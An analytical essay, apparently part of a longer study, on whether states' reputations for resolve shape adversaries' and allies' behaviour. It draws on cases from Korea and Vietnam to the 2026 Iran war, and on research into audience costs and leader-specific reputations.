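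The two sides therefore agree on more than their articles suggest. Saddam's reasoning counts against the idea that leaders ignore a state's past behavior, but also against a state using force merely to show that its threats are real. If other governments see the United States as he did, they already expect bombing and doubt only what would follow, so another short air campaign would do little to make US threats more effective.

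## Whether a reputation carries over to other crises, leaders and allies

Saddam Hussein based his 2003 estimate of how many casualties the United States would accept on what it had done in Lebanon, Somalia and Kosovo, all under earlier presidents. If most leaders reasoned like this, a retreat in one place would harm a government's reputation everywhere, and its successors' reputations too. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's 2015 statistics suggest that something similar happens, since even states that had received no concession became more likely to challenge a state that had yielded. But those statistics can't show whether the challengers had drawn a conclusion about the country or about its leader. They also leave out allies, whom governments often have in mind when they talk about credibility.

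### Soviet leaders and American wars in the Third World

During the Cold War the United States intervened in several poor countries where it had few interests of its own, largely to deter Moscow. Hopf's *Peripheral Visions* (1994) examines what Soviet leaders learned from crises in such places between 1965 and 1990. Some were Soviet gains, as in Vietnam, Angola and Nicaragua. Others were losses, such as the 1966 coup in Ghana, which removed a president friendly to Moscow, and the American invasion of Grenada in 1983.

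The strong reputational view predicts that Soviet leaders would take each Soviet gain as a sign that Washington would give way elsewhere, and each loss as a warning. Vietnam should have been an easy case for this view, because no other American defeat was as large or as public. Hopf concludes that the theory fails even there. *The Credibility Trap* (Fisher 2016), an article for the news site Vox, reports Hopf's finding that Soviet leaders never inferred from Vietnam that they could test American commitments elsewhere, and were puzzled that the Americans had sacrificed so many lives for a war they had clearly lost.

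Their reaction makes sense because about 58,000 Americans had died in Vietnam, so observers already knew that the United States would endure a great deal for a minor ally. Moscow may have learned more from the Korean War. An opinion piece in The Japan Times (2020) cites Cold War historians who think that the American intervention, which Stalin had not expected, strongly influenced his view of whether Washington would resist communist attacks elsewhere. The two findings are compatible, since an act that surprises observers should change their beliefs more than one that confirms what they already thought.

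Soviet leaders did learn from American conduct in the Middle East. Hopf thinks Washington strengthened its credibility there through economic and military aid and diplomatic leverage, not military action. Egypt, for instance, moved from the Soviet side to the American one during the 1970s. In his view, Moscow drew far more discouraging lessons about the Middle East from this than it drew about Latin America from the invasion of Grenada. So American conduct did affect Soviet expectations, but mainly about the region where it took place. In the earlier carry-over example, s looks low between regions and higher within one.

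An observer's existing beliefs also affect the lessons it draws. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union for most of this period, was committed to "offensive detente", a policy of easing tension with the West while still seeking gains in the Third World. This kept him from drawing the deterrent lessons that Washington was trying to teach. A state can therefore make all the sacrifices needed to demonstrate its resolve and gain nothing, because its adversary has a reason to ignore the demonstration.

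In *Fighting for Credibility*, Harvey and Mitton object that Hopf tested too simple a theory, in which an adversary's assessment depends entirely on lessons from earlier conflicts. They say no prominent deterrence theorist believes this. They also doubt that a rivalry between two nuclear superpowers is a good guide to confrontations between the United States and much weaker states. They argue that lessons carried over between those confrontations, for example from Bosnia in 1992–95 to the Kosovo crisis of 1999.

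The first objection is fair to the theorists, but it is a weaker defense of American policy in Vietnam, because officials justified the war with something close to the strong version. If Soviet leaders did not conclude from the defeat that the United States would back down elsewhere, the main argument for staying was wrong about its most important audience.

### Syria in 2013 and Crimea in 2014

In August 2012 Barack Obama warned the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line" and bring enormous consequences. A year later Assad's forces killed about 1,400 people with sarin gas near Damascus. Obama prepared air strikes and asked Congress to authorise them, but never ordered them. Six months later Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine. Fisher quotes the columnist Marc Thiessen, who wrote that Vladimir Putin expected Obama to talk tough over Ukraine and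 then look for a way out, as he had with Assad.

The first problem is that Obama may not have backed down at all. After Secretary of State John Kerry remarked that Assad could avoid the strikes by surrendering his chemical weapons, Putin took up the offer and persuaded Assad to accept it. Harvey and Mitton count this as a clear success for the threat. In their account, Assad and Putin both decided that an American air campaign was too likely and would do them too much harm. If that's right, Putin had recently seen evidence that Obama's threats could be serious, which should have made him more cautious over Crimea.

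"Clear victory" now looks too strong, because in April 2017 a sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and international investigators held Assad's government responsible. But what matters here is how Putin read the deal in early 2014, when he could not have known about the later attack. He could have noticed both that Obama was ready to bomb and that Obama was relieved not to.

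There is little direct evidence about Putin's reasoning. The journalist Julia Ioffe asked officials and experts in Moscow about the supposed link and, according to Fisher, concluded that Putin had acted for reasons specific to Ukraine. Some of the people she asked did not even seem to follow the argument. This is some evidence against the link, because they would probably have been familiar with an idea that had driven the decision. But few people took part in the decision, and a Russian official has no reason to tell an American reporter that American weakness had invited the seizure.

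The circumstances explain much of Russia's actions in Ukraine without Syria. A protest movement had just driven out Ukraine's pro-Russian president, Russia had a major naval base in Crimea, and the United States had never promised to fight for Ukraine. Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, when American troops were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan and few people thought President George W. Bush reluctant to use force. The claim about Syria is therefore unproven, and Syria was probably a minor influence at most. But Fisher overstates the opposite case when he says that political scientists have repeatedly disproven the whole idea of reputational credibility, because the 2015 statistics are substantial evidence for part of it.

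### Ukraine and Taiwan

Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 raised the same question about China and Taiwan. Myrick and Wang (2026), in *Today Ukraine, Tomorrow Taiwan?*, divide the argument into three steps:

1. Formation: a new challenger sees how the defender responds to a crisis and reassesses its reputation.
2. Transfer: the challenger infers how the defender would behave in a different crisis.
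3. Deterrence: expecting that response, the challenger changes what it wants to do.

They tested these steps in China in March 2022 with a framing experiment, describing the same events to people in different ways and comparing their answers. When the American response to the invasion appeared weak, respondents saw the United States as less resolute, but their attitudes toward Taiwan did not change.

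So a reputation formed, but it did not lead to the outcome that worries Washington. It may not have transferred to Taiwan, if respondents thought that the United States cared much more about Taiwan than about Ukraine and would fight only for Taiwan. Or it may have transferred without affecting deterrence, if respondents expected a weaker defence of Taiwan but wanted the same policy anyway, like the eager challenger in the carry-over example, who would have attacked even without a retreat.

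If a reputation doesn't carry over from one crisis to another, a government could fix that just by making the two look more alike, which it might do by accident when it announces that Taiwan's fate depends on Ukraine's. It is harder to fix a reputation that carries over but fails to deter, because deterrence depends on how much the challenger wants the prize. The experiment also implies that a stronger American response over Ukraine would not have made these respondents more cautious about Taiwan.

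But they were members of the public, and China's leaders would decide whether to invade. Leaders know far more about American forces and would suffer the consequences of a mistake themselves, so they might watch the American response more closely or give it almost no weight compared with the military balance. At least some Chinese specialists were watching. *Can the U.S. Deter China?*, a CSIS commentary on a Chinese analyst's May 2022 article, reports his argument that Washington was determined to punish Russia partly to change China's calculations about Taiwan. An analyst who thinks a response is aimed at his own country may discount it as a performance or take it as a sign of how much Washington cares.

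The invasion did affect Chinese opinion in another way. *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* describes two online experiments, with 4,008 people in June 2022 and 3,193 in June 2023. Information about the invasion modestly increased support for using military force, including against Taiwan. Respondents became more likely to think that peaceful solutions were infeasible, that force could be morally acceptable and that it would succeed. Their estimates of the economic and military costs of using force barely changed. Information about Western countermeasures seems to have offset only part of the increase in support.

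In these experiments, the lesson that carried over to other crises was mostly about war, and it came from Russia's example. If leaders react the same way, a debate about whether Washington looked weak in Ukraine leaves out much of what an observer in Beijing could learn there.

### What a new leader inherits

In 1982 the political scientist Robert Jervis asked whether a president who acts boldly leads other governments to expect boldness from his successors, or only from him. If a reputation belongs to the leader who earned it, a country can shed a bad one by replacing that leader. Otherwise, a retreat also harms later governments that had no part in it.

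Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, argue that a reputation attaches mainly to whoever has the most influence over the decision. They reason that observers want accurate predictions, so they should study the people or institutions that will decide. This implies judging a dictator as an individual, but judging a heavily constrained leader mostly by the country's record. Whose reputation matters can also vary by issue within one government, because a democratic leader usually has more control over national security than over monetary policy. Observers have less reason to set aside the previous leader's reputation when the new leader comes from the same schools or social group and thinks similarly.

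American officials faced this problem after Stalin's death. When his successors began denouncing him in 1956, the officials wondered whether the aim was to win respectability abroad by breaking with the past. A 1960 document described Khrushchev as lacking Stalin's arbitrary control.

Renshon and colleagues tested their theory in two survey experiments, one about a conflict between countries A and B and the other about a detailed confrontation between the United States and Iran. In each, they varied whether a country had stood firm or backed down before, and whether the same leader was still in charge. They measured reputation as how much the earlier behaviour changed the expected chance that the country would stand firm now. The table shows, with invented numbers, how the design separates the country's reputation from the leader's.

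| | Expected to stand firm, having stood firm before | Expected to stand firm, having backed down before | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same leader | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| New leader | 65% | 45% | 20 points |

The 20 points that remain under a new leader must belong to the country, and the 10 that disappear must belong to the old leader. These numbers match the proportions that Renshon and colleagues found. A leader's reputation was about half the size of the country's, so about two thirds of the effect of past behaviour survives a change of leader. The leader's share was larger when respondents learned that the leader had more influence over foreign policy, as the theory predicts.

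The two experiments gave nearly identical results, which is reassuring. Respondents who knew only that "country A" once backed down had little else to go on, but those given the Iran scenario had much more to consider and still used the record of past behavior.

The result also fits the 2015 study of disputes, in which a state's record still mattered after its leader changed. Comparing kinds of government would be a stronger test. If Renshon and colleagues are right, a retreat by a dictator who controls foreign policy should stop attracting challengers soon after he loses power, while a retreat by a parliamentary government should keep attracting them for years.

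### Khrushchev's view of Eisenhower and Kennedy

Lupton (2021) gives leaders a larger role in *Reputation for Resolve*, arguing that they acquire personal reputations separate from those of their predecessors and their states. A new leader's statements create expectations, and a leader who fails to act on them suffers serious consequences. The balance of power, the stakes and the state's existing reputation matter most at the start, when observers know little about the leader. The leader's first words and actions are also especially important, because a reputation is hard to change once formed.

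Besides survey experiments, she studied how Khrushchev judged two American presidents, Dwight Eisenhower and Kennedy. The comparison is a good one because he was judging the same country both times, with Berlin in dispute. *Roundtable Review 14-12*, a set of reviews of the book (Debs, Blankenship and colleagues, 2023), reports her finding that he assessed the two presidents differently and responded to both their statements and their actions. The Bay of Pigs landing failed three months into Kennedy's presidency, and on her theory irresolute acts do the most damage early in a leader's tenure. Kennedy worried that this failure and his poor showing at Vienna had made him look weak.

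Khrushchev's conduct over Berlin fits this account. He let his deadline pass under Eisenhower, then set another at his first meeting with Kennedy. If he had thought only about the country's record, a change of president would have given him little reason to try again. But East Germans were leaving through Berlin in large numbers, and he had more missiles than in 1958, so he might have set a new deadline even if Eisenhower had stayed in office and remained firm.

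The reviewers think the book's main categories are hard to separate. Brian Blankenship points out that the meaning of a leader's statement or retreat depends on the situation, so it is hard to measure the effect of past behaviour apart from its context. Kathleen Powers adds that enemies may look for evidence that confirms what they already think. Jennifer Spindel asks whether a reputation starts to form before the leader takes office. If it does, early statements should have mattered less for Joe Biden, who became president after a long career in Congress.

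Lupton suggests in her reply that in a dictatorship built around one person, the leader's reputation may become the state's more quickly. Renshon and colleagues would expect observers there to judge the leader personally. The two views predict much the same thing while the dictator is in power. They differ about what happens after he dies, when his successor would inherit more of his reputation if Lupton is right and less if Renshon and colleagues are.

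Her findings and theirs are otherwise easy to reconcile. A new leader starts with much of the country's reputation, and observers rely on it less as they learn about the person. A government that inherits an unpopular war therefore has a limited chance to leave it with little damage to its reputation. Observers may blame a withdrawal partly on the leader who began the war, but they will also treat it as early evidence about the leader who ends it.

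### What allies want from a partner

An ally wants a partner that is willing to fight, has forces available when needed, and won't drag it into somebody else's war. A state with a strong reputation for resolve can therefore still be considered an unreliable ally.

Suppose an ally thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its partner would come to its defence, and a 90 percent chance that the partner's forces would then be enough. It is protected in 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent, of cases. The partner now goes to war for a third country. The ally is impressed and raises its estimate of the partner's willingness to 80 percent, but half the partner's army is now on another continent, so the chance that its help would be enough falls to 60 percent. The ally's protection falls to 48 percent. Even if it became certain that the partner would come, it would have only 60 percent, which is less than before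 the war. (The numbers are invented and leave out the risk that the distant war spreads to the ally.)

The United States fought in Vietnam partly to reassure its allies, and American leaders feared that leaving would shake those allies' confidence. But European allies largely cheered the withdrawal, according to research by Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Spindel summarised in Good Authority's *Did the U.S. withdrawal from Afghanistan harm U.S. credibility?* (2023). The war had been making them feel less secure, and they expected the withdrawal to free money, equipment and attention for Europe's defence.

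Mercer notes that the French worried American resolve would spread the Korean War. Fisher reports the same fear among British officials.

Iain Henry builds a general argument from cases like these in *What Allies Want* (2020). He distinguishes loyalty, which means standing by every ally in any dispute, from reliability, which depends on whether a partner's conduct serves the interests of the ally that is watching. His main example is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, when China shelled islands near the mainland that the Nationalist government on Taiwan held. Several American allies feared a war over these islands more than damage to America's reputation, and they would have thought better of the United States if it had been less loyal to Taiwan.

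Jennifer Lind found the same attitude among Asian allies more recently. Fisher, writing in 2016, quotes her as saying that these allies wanted no war in the Taiwan Strait under any circumstances and feared that the Americans would one day fight one. She also found that allies invoke American credibility opportunistically, almost always about conflicts that directly involve them. After Obama decided not to bomb Syria, King Abdullah II of neighbouring Jordan said he believed in American power more than Obama did. Remarks like this are better evidence of what Jordan wanted in Syria than of whether it expected the United States to abandon Jordan, for which they are poor evidence.

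A state's record is still relevant to allies. Miller found that in the alliances before 1914, states with a reputation for reliability had an easier time finding reliable partners. That reputation concerned how they treated the partners they already had. Italy was allied to Germany and Austria-Hungary, but in 1902 it secretly promised France that it would stay neutral if Germany attacked. A government considering an alliance with Italy would have learned much more about Italy's reliability from that promise than from how resolutely Italy fought a colonial war in Africa.

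So a government should worry about its reputation carrying over from one ally to another in a similar position. If the United States abandoned a treaty ally that had been attacked without provocation, Japan and Poland would have good reason to wonder whether it would abandon them too. Henry's argument is consistent with this, because all three allies would want the same thing from Washington.

### The withdrawal from Afghanistan

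After the US withdrew from Afghanistan in August 2021, the retired admiral Mark Montgomery said that Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Baltic states must be asking whether Americans would die for them. The Biden administration replied that leaving had freed troops and intelligence resources for threats from Russia and China.

D. G. Kim, Joshua Byun and Jiyoung Ko tested both claims in early 2022 with surveys in the United States, South Korea and China. They reminded some respondents of the withdrawal and compared their answers with those of respondents who got no reminder. Good Authority reports that Americans who got the reminder expected foreigners to have less confidence in American military support, although the effect was small. The reminder had no discernible effect on how willing South Koreans and Chinese thought the United States was to defend its allies. When the researchers added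 that the withdrawal might let Washington shift forces to East Asia, respondents in both countries became more confident in American promises.

The Chinese answers are especially interesting because the promises are meant to deter China. If only the South Koreans had become more confident, wishful thinking could explain it.

An important limitation of the experiment is that nearly everyone already knew about the withdrawal. If the news had damaged American standing in August, both groups would already have thought less of the United States by early 2022, and a reminder would have added little. The lack of an effect among South Koreans and Chinese is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. The message about shifting forces is stronger evidence because it told people something many had probably not considered, and it moved their views in the direction the resources argument predicts.

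Afghanistan was also not a treaty ally, as Kim and colleagues emphasise, so South Koreans, who do have a treaty, may have learned little from its abandonment. People in Taiwan and Ukraine, who have no such treaty, could more easily have seen themselves in the Afghans' position. Indians might have drawn different conclusions, since India is close enough to Afghanistan to suffer from what followed.

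### Restraint as reassurance

Six months after the withdrawal, Biden ruled out sending American troops to Ukraine and relied on sanctions and extensive but restricted military aid. Donald Trump called the response weak, and John Bolton, his former national security adviser, said it gave Putin a "freebie". Herzog, Sukin and Lanoszka (2025), in *Reliable Not Reckless*, question the assumption behind such criticism, that a country proves itself a dependable ally through dramatic displays of military resolve.

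A related journal article, *Winning Hearts and Minds?*, uses public opinion surveys from 24 countries across six continents. It treats restraint and resolve as two ways to reassure people, each effective under some conditions, and links the difference partly to people's existing beliefs about force. Someone who thinks military action usually makes a crisis worse will presumably find a cautious protector more reassuring than a bold one. A government then cannot reassure every ally with the same behavior, and may have to choose which allies to reassure.

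Restraint over Ukraine also protected allies. Sending American troops to fight Russians could have started a war between nuclear powers, and the NATO members next to Russia and Ukraine would have been among the first places it reached. Some people in those countries may still have wanted Biden to do more, because they feared that Russia would attack them next if it won. They had to weigh that danger against the danger of a wider war, since a reputation for resolve helps deter an attack but doesn't protect allies from the escalation that more resolve could cause.

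## Why leaders act to protect their reputation

Many allies preferred American restraint, and Soviet leaders did not conclude from Vietnam that the United States would give way elsewhere. American officials had gone to war partly because they expected the opposite. Press noticed that the officials he studied worried constantly about what Moscow would learn from their retreats, but hardly used Moscow's own retreats to predict what it would do. If an adversary's record is such a poor guide to its behavior, it is strange for leaders to sacrifice lives to protect their own country's record.

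Leaders may be right that their record matters, or they may misjudge how others see them. They may also fear punishment at home, or value honour for its own sake. One leader could have all of these reasons at once.

### Leaders may be right

Reputation may matter mostly before a crisis begins, which would explain much of the puzzle. Evidence that states which back down face more challenges supports this explanation. If it is right, an official in a crisis could sensibly ignore Khrushchev's old deadlines and still worry about how a retreat would look to a challenger five years later.

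A leader may also be judged by many governments at once, whereas an official judging an adversary has only one to assess. Suppose that ten potential challengers are watching, and that each independently has only a 10 percent chance of judging by past behaviour. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A leader could therefore agree with Press that most adversaries don't judge by past behaviour and still want to protect a record of keeping commitments.

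Dafoe and colleagues suggest another answer, based on what they call a signalling reputation, a reputation for doing what one says. Observers believe the threats of a leader who has this reputation, and otherwise judge the leader by power and interests. Khrushchev had made and dropped several threats, so under this theory American officials would have judged him by his missiles and his stake in Berlin, as Press found they did. But those officials may have thought that their own government still had a reputation for keeping its word, which it could lose. Press's cases cannot distinguish this theory from his own, because the adversary had already backed down in those cases.

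If leaders protect their reputation because it is useful, they should try harder when it is worth more. Dafoe and colleagues cite several studies that fit this prediction. Barbara Walter found that governments have more incentive to resist separatists when many other groups might make similar claims on valuable land. Todd Sechser found that states are more likely to resist threats from challengers that are nearby, powerful or historically aggressive, which he takes as signs that the two sides will face each other again. But conceding land or weapons to a powerful neighbour is dangerous in itself, so Sechser's result would partly hold even if leaders did not care about their reputation.

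### Leaders may misjudge their audience

A column in The American Conservative suggests that leaders assume their opponents are more aggressive and less rational than themselves. A leader who believes this will expect any hesitation to invite an attack, even though he would not attack an opponent who hesitated.

There is good evidence that American leaders have misjudged their allies. According to The New Republic, Truman feared in June 1950 that failing to stop the North Koreans would undermine European confidence in American protection, but the French were more afraid of American resolve. The Afghanistan experiments found a similar gap between the conclusions Americans expected foreigners to draw and those that South Koreans and Chinese drew.

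The evidence about adversaries is more mixed. US officials were probably wrong about what Soviet leaders would infer from a defeat in Vietnam. But the intervention in Korea may well have impressed Stalin, so Truman may have been right about the Soviets even if he was wrong about the French.

Governments also get little feedback that would correct such mistakes. After a state fights for its reputation, its leaders can credit the war if nobody challenges them in the next ten years and blame an earlier sign of weakness if somebody does, so neither outcome gives them reason to doubt that fighting was worthwhile.

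### Leaders may fear punishment at home

The New Republic writes that Lyndon Johnson thought backing down in Vietnam would weaken him at home while he was trying to pass his domestic programme. A leader in this position has a reason to protect his record of keeping commitments even if he believes no foreign government pays attention to it.

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models how this could affect a crisis. Two leaders confront each other in public, and at each moment each can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs audience costs, which grow as the confrontation continues.

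Snyder and Borghard (2011) explain in *The Cost of Empty Threats* that, in the model, these costs make escalation informative and can also trap a leader. Escalation is informative because a leader who does not intend to fight would rather back down early, while these costs are low. In the earlier islet example, the state would lose 20 units by fighting if reputation abroad didn't matter. If the leader would lose 10 units at home by backing down, he backs down. Once that loss has grown to 25, he prefers to fight, and an adversary that understands this has a reason to give way. But if both leaders reach that point before either gives way, they can end up in a war that neither would have chosen at the start. Fearon expected these costs to help democracies in particular, because their leaders answer to voters.

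Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, tested for such costs with survey experiments. American adults read about a country that invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, he threatened to push the invaders out by force and then did nothing. About a third of respondents disapproved of the president who stayed out, and about half disapproved of the one who made the empty threat, a difference of 16 percentage points. The invasion succeeded in both versions, so the difference came from the threat.

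According to Dafoe and colleagues, Tomz found that respondents disapproved because they worried about the country's reputation and credibility. A president may therefore be right to fear voters' disapproval even if the voters are wrong about what foreigners will conclude.

The experiment supports only part of Fearon's model. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz found higher costs when a president backed down after fighting had begun, but no evidence that earlier displays of force raised them. In Fearon's model, leaders signal their resolve by gradually raising the cost of backing down before any fighting, and presidents may not be able to do this by moving ships. They may be able to raise the cost through their choice of words, since Dafoe and colleagues report that more specific threats produce larger costs.

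Tomz also compared making an empty threat with staying out of the crisis, which a president can no longer do once he has made a threat. His choice is then between backing down and going to war. If war would lower his approval by 25 points, a 16-point drop for backing down would not be enough to make him fight.

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They give four reasons:

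- Leaders rarely make threats clear enough to trap them. They usually warn of unspecified consequences, which lets them say later that the threat did not cover what happened, or that a boycott was the promised response.
- Voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.
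- Voters who dislike looking weak dislike it whether or not their leader made a threat.
- Authoritarian governments do not understand a democratic leader's domestic position in the way the theory requires.

Dafoe and colleagues report that the historian Marc Trachtenberg studied about a dozen great-power crises and concluded that audience costs did not play a major role in any of them. He also thought that opponents ignored leaders who did commit themselves publicly. Slantchev replied that part of this criticism is misplaced, because the theory does not specify which types of government can generate audience costs. This reply defends the model, but not the popular claim that democracies have an advantage in crises.

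The lack of historical cases in which voters punished leaders for empty threats is weaker evidence than it seems. If leaders fear this punishment, they will avoid making empty threats, and there will be few cases to find. Snyder and Borghard agree that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but think they do so mainly because bluffing is bad policy.

Dafoe has proposed a broader version of audience costs, in which voters punish a leader for backing down after anything that puts the nation's honour or credibility at stake, with or without an explicit threat. This version fits both the experiments and the history. It also answers Press's puzzle better than the narrow version, because it gives leaders a reason to worry about looking weak in disputes where they never promised to do anything. But it cannot explain how threats make a leader's position more credible, as Fearon's model was meant to do, unless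 the threat itself adds to the punishment.

### Leaders may value honour for its own sake

Status is a rank that other states recognise by deferring to whoever holds it. A government may want status because deference brings concessions, or just because losing status is humiliating. Thucydides listed honour, fear and interest as the reasons Athens held on to its empire.

Dafoe and colleagues think it is largely futile to argue about whether leaders want reputation and status as ends in themselves or for the benefits they bring. A person who will take revenge whatever the consequences makes more believable threats than one who weighs the consequences first. A sense of honour can therefore serve a state's interests even if its leader acts simply out of anger. Their most extreme example is the American threat to start a nuclear war if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. Carrying out the threat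 would have been suicidal, but a leader bound to do so might have deterred the attack.

The two motives still lead to different behaviour in some situations. A leader who only wants the benefits of a reputation should care less about a humiliation that nobody else will learn of, or one that comes when there is little time left to benefit. A leader moved by honour should mind both. Dafoe compared leaders' behaviour early and late in their time in office, and found evidence that they care more about reputation early on, when observers know little about them and they have years left to benefit. This suggests that calculation is at least part of the motive.

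### Differences between leaders and between voters

In *Who Fights for Reputation* (2018), Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that leaders in the same international situation value reputation differently, and that much of the difference comes from a personality trait called self-monitoring. High self-monitors watch how they come across and adjust their behaviour to make the right impression, while low self-monitors act more on their own beliefs. She expects high self-monitors to be more willing to use force to protect a reputation for resolve, and tests this with surveys, historians' ratings of presidents, and studies of Jimmy Carter, Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton.

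Carter, whom she classes as a low self-monitor, faced such a choice in 1978, when Soviet and Cuban forces were helping Ethiopia in a war against Somalia. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted to send an aircraft carrier to the area to show American resolve, but Carter refused. The two men had the same intelligence and faced the same adversary, but disagreed about whether showing resolve was worthwhile.

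Self-monitoring could also help explain Press's asymmetry. People who constantly think about how they appear may assume that others are watching them closely, yet study other people's records no more carefully than anyone else does.

Allan Dafoe and Devin Caughey compared American presidents from the South, where a "culture of honor" is said to make people quicker to respond to insults, with presidents from elsewhere. They used a formal model to predict that leaders who care more about a reputation for resolve will use force more often in disputes, have longer and deadlier disputes, and win more often. They report that the evidence fits these predictions. In the version published in 2016, disputes under Southern presidents were twice as likely to involve American force, lasted twice as long on average, and were three times as likely to end in an American victory.

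These are large differences, but there have been few Southern presidents, and they also differed from the others in party and period. A culture of honour may also make violence more acceptable, which would lead to more use of force and longer disputes even if the president did not care what foreigners thought.

Voters also disagree about what damages a country's reputation. In *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs*, Brutger and Kertzer (2018) used survey experiments and automated text analysis to study what Americans mean by their country's reputation. Hawks worry that the country will look inconsistent, while doves worry just as much that it will look belligerent. A president who drops a threat therefore damages the country's reputation in the eyes of hawks, but one who carries it out may damage it in the eyes of doves. This may be why Snyder and Borghard found no dovish public that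 punished a leader for an empty threat.

### Korea, the Mayaguez and Somalia

Leaders sometimes have a reason to claim falsely that they are fighting for reputation, because the claim makes a small stake sound large and is hard to disprove. The claim looks like a pretext if officials make it in speeches but never among themselves, or if they wanted the same war before any commitment was in question. Their conduct during the war is also evidence, since a government that cares about looking resolute should avoid actions that make it look eager to leave the war.

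Truman's public reasons for fighting in Korea match the private record. He told Americans that failing to respond would invite aggression elsewhere. At his first meeting with advisers after the invasion, General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the United States had to draw the line somewhere, and Truman agreed. The government had not been looking for a reason to fight there. Its military planners had judged that South Korea had little strategic value, and it had withdrawn its combat troops the year before. So reputation was very probably a real motive, although Truman also had to think about Japan's security and about Republicans who accused him of losing China to the communists.

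In May 1975, less than two weeks after the fall of Saigon, Cambodian forces seized an American merchant ship, the Mayaguez. President Gerald Ford publicly stressed the need to rescue the crew. In the National Security Council, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger argued that the United States had to draw a line and act firmly, even though this was not the ideal occasion. Ford sent marines to an island where he wrongly believed the Cambodians were holding the crew, and ordered air strikes on the mainland. The Cambodians released the crew unharmed, but 41 American servicemen died in the operation, about as many as there were in the crew. Officials gave reputation more weight in private than in public, so it was not a pretext. Ford's approval rating rose by about 11 points, but this does not prove that he acted to raise it.

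Somalia is the most doubtful of the three. On 7 October 1993, four days after a battle in Mogadishu in which 18 American soldiers died, Clinton announced that he was sending reinforcements. He warned that if the United States simply left, aggressors would conclude that killing Americans was the way to change its policies. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Reluctance to Back Down Is No Reason to Fight* (2026) quotes him predicting that "it would be open season on Americans."

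But in the same speech he promised to have nearly all the troops out by the end of March 1994. Setting a departure date a few days after the losses did little to persuade anyone that American policy would stay the same when Americans were killed. Clinton may have believed that leaving in six months would do less damage than leaving at once. He may also have talked about credibility to make the withdrawal look less like a defeat. Either way, concern for reputation affected how he left Somalia more than whether he left.

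An adviser's profession matters when historians interpret such records. Casler analysed the text of two collections of American national security documents and found that concerns about credibility change how hawkish diplomats are relative to military officers. He attributes this to what each organisation teaches its members. A file full of diplomats' memos may therefore make reputation look more important to a decision than it was. Bradley's remark about Korea is stronger evidence because he was a soldier.

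### How fighting can damage a reputation

A leader who fights to protect a reputation may still fail to protect it, if Schwartz is right that a war can leave a country weary and that foreign governments notice.

He expects this weariness most after defeats, costly wars, wars for regime change and wars that involve few direct security interests. The last condition is a problem for Schelling's argument, because a state that fights mainly for its reputation is fighting where its other interests are small. The wars it would justify are therefore especially likely to produce weariness.

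Schwartz tested the argument with survey experiments on the public and on members of the British Parliament, statistics on party manifestos and military disputes, and case studies of the First World War and the first Iraq war. Contrary to the sceptics, he found that backing down does harm a state's reputation, all else equal, but that weariness can do as much harm or more.

In the islet example, fighting was worth −20 without reputation and +15 after adding 35 units for the reputation the state would keep. If there is a 40 percent chance that the war leaves the country visibly weary, and this would lower its reputation by 50 units, the expected value of R falls from 35 to 15 and the total falls to −5. The state should now give way, even though fighting would still help its reputation on average.

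Somalia shows how hard it is to separate the effect of public weariness on a state's reputation from the effect of retreat. On 11 October 1993, four days after Clinton's speech, an American ship carrying military trainers turned back from Port-au-Prince in Haiti, where a hostile crowd on the dock was shouting about Somalia. The crowd had evidently learned something from events there. A hawk would say it learned from Clinton's decision to leave, while Schwartz could say it learned from the public reaction that made him leave. They would disagree about what Clinton should have done in October, but both accounts suggest that the United States would have kept more of its reputation if it had not expanded its aims in Somalia.

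### The 2026 war with Iran

In early 2026 the United States and Israel launched air strikes on Iran, and reputation may have been part of the American motive. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation quotes Nadia Schadlow, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, who noted that he had promised about two months earlier to back Iranian protesters and that people were upset when nothing happened. She thought this stayed in the back of his mind, and that after the strikes no one would doubt that the United States would act when it said it would. She was no longer in the government, so this is an informed guess, and records of the private discussions would be much better evidence.

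Schwartz's theory gives a reason to doubt her prediction. In March, polls already showed relatively strong American opposition to the war, an early sign of the weariness he describes. If that weariness lasts, other governments may conclude that the United States is quick to bomb but reluctant to do so again.

By 26 June 2026, the United States and Iran had agreed on a memorandum of understanding to end their conflict and were still negotiating. Many American commentators criticised the memorandum for making the United States look weak. Duck of Minerva's *How the Iran War harms U.S. deterrence* (2026), a blog post published that day, argues that the war had already harmed deterrence in another way, by using up munitions. It cites reports by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, which found that stocks of key types had fallen to levels that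 would constrain American operations against China.

Allies were also unhappy. Boris Pistorius, Germany's defence minister, complained in March that nobody had consulted the Europeans beforehand and said it was not their war. This is consistent with *Winning Hearts and Minds?*, which found that people in many countries were reassured when the United States stayed out of the fighting in Ukraine.

The munitions argument holds whether or not observers judge by past actions. If Press is right, China's leaders will pay attention to the munitions shortage and ignore the demonstration of resolve. If Schelling is right, they will also consider the resolve, but the war helps deterrence only if they learn enough about American willingness to outweigh the shortage. They might not learn much, because another air campaign is weak evidence of whether the United States would accept heavy losses over Taiwan.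 But factories can replace munitions in a few years and a reputation might last longer, so the balance could look better by the end of the decade than it did in June 2026.

### What officials and scholars thought would deter China

The same post reports two surveys from the winter of 2022–23, one of former American foreign policy officials and one of international relations scholars at American institutions. Respondents ranked five ways to deter China from military action against American interests, from 5 (most effective) to 1 (least effective). One was standing firm in disputes with other countries. One randomly chosen group read nothing more about this option, a second read that it would enhance America's reputation for resolve, and a third read that it would weaken America's ability to deny China a quick success. The table gives the average ranks for the first and third groups.

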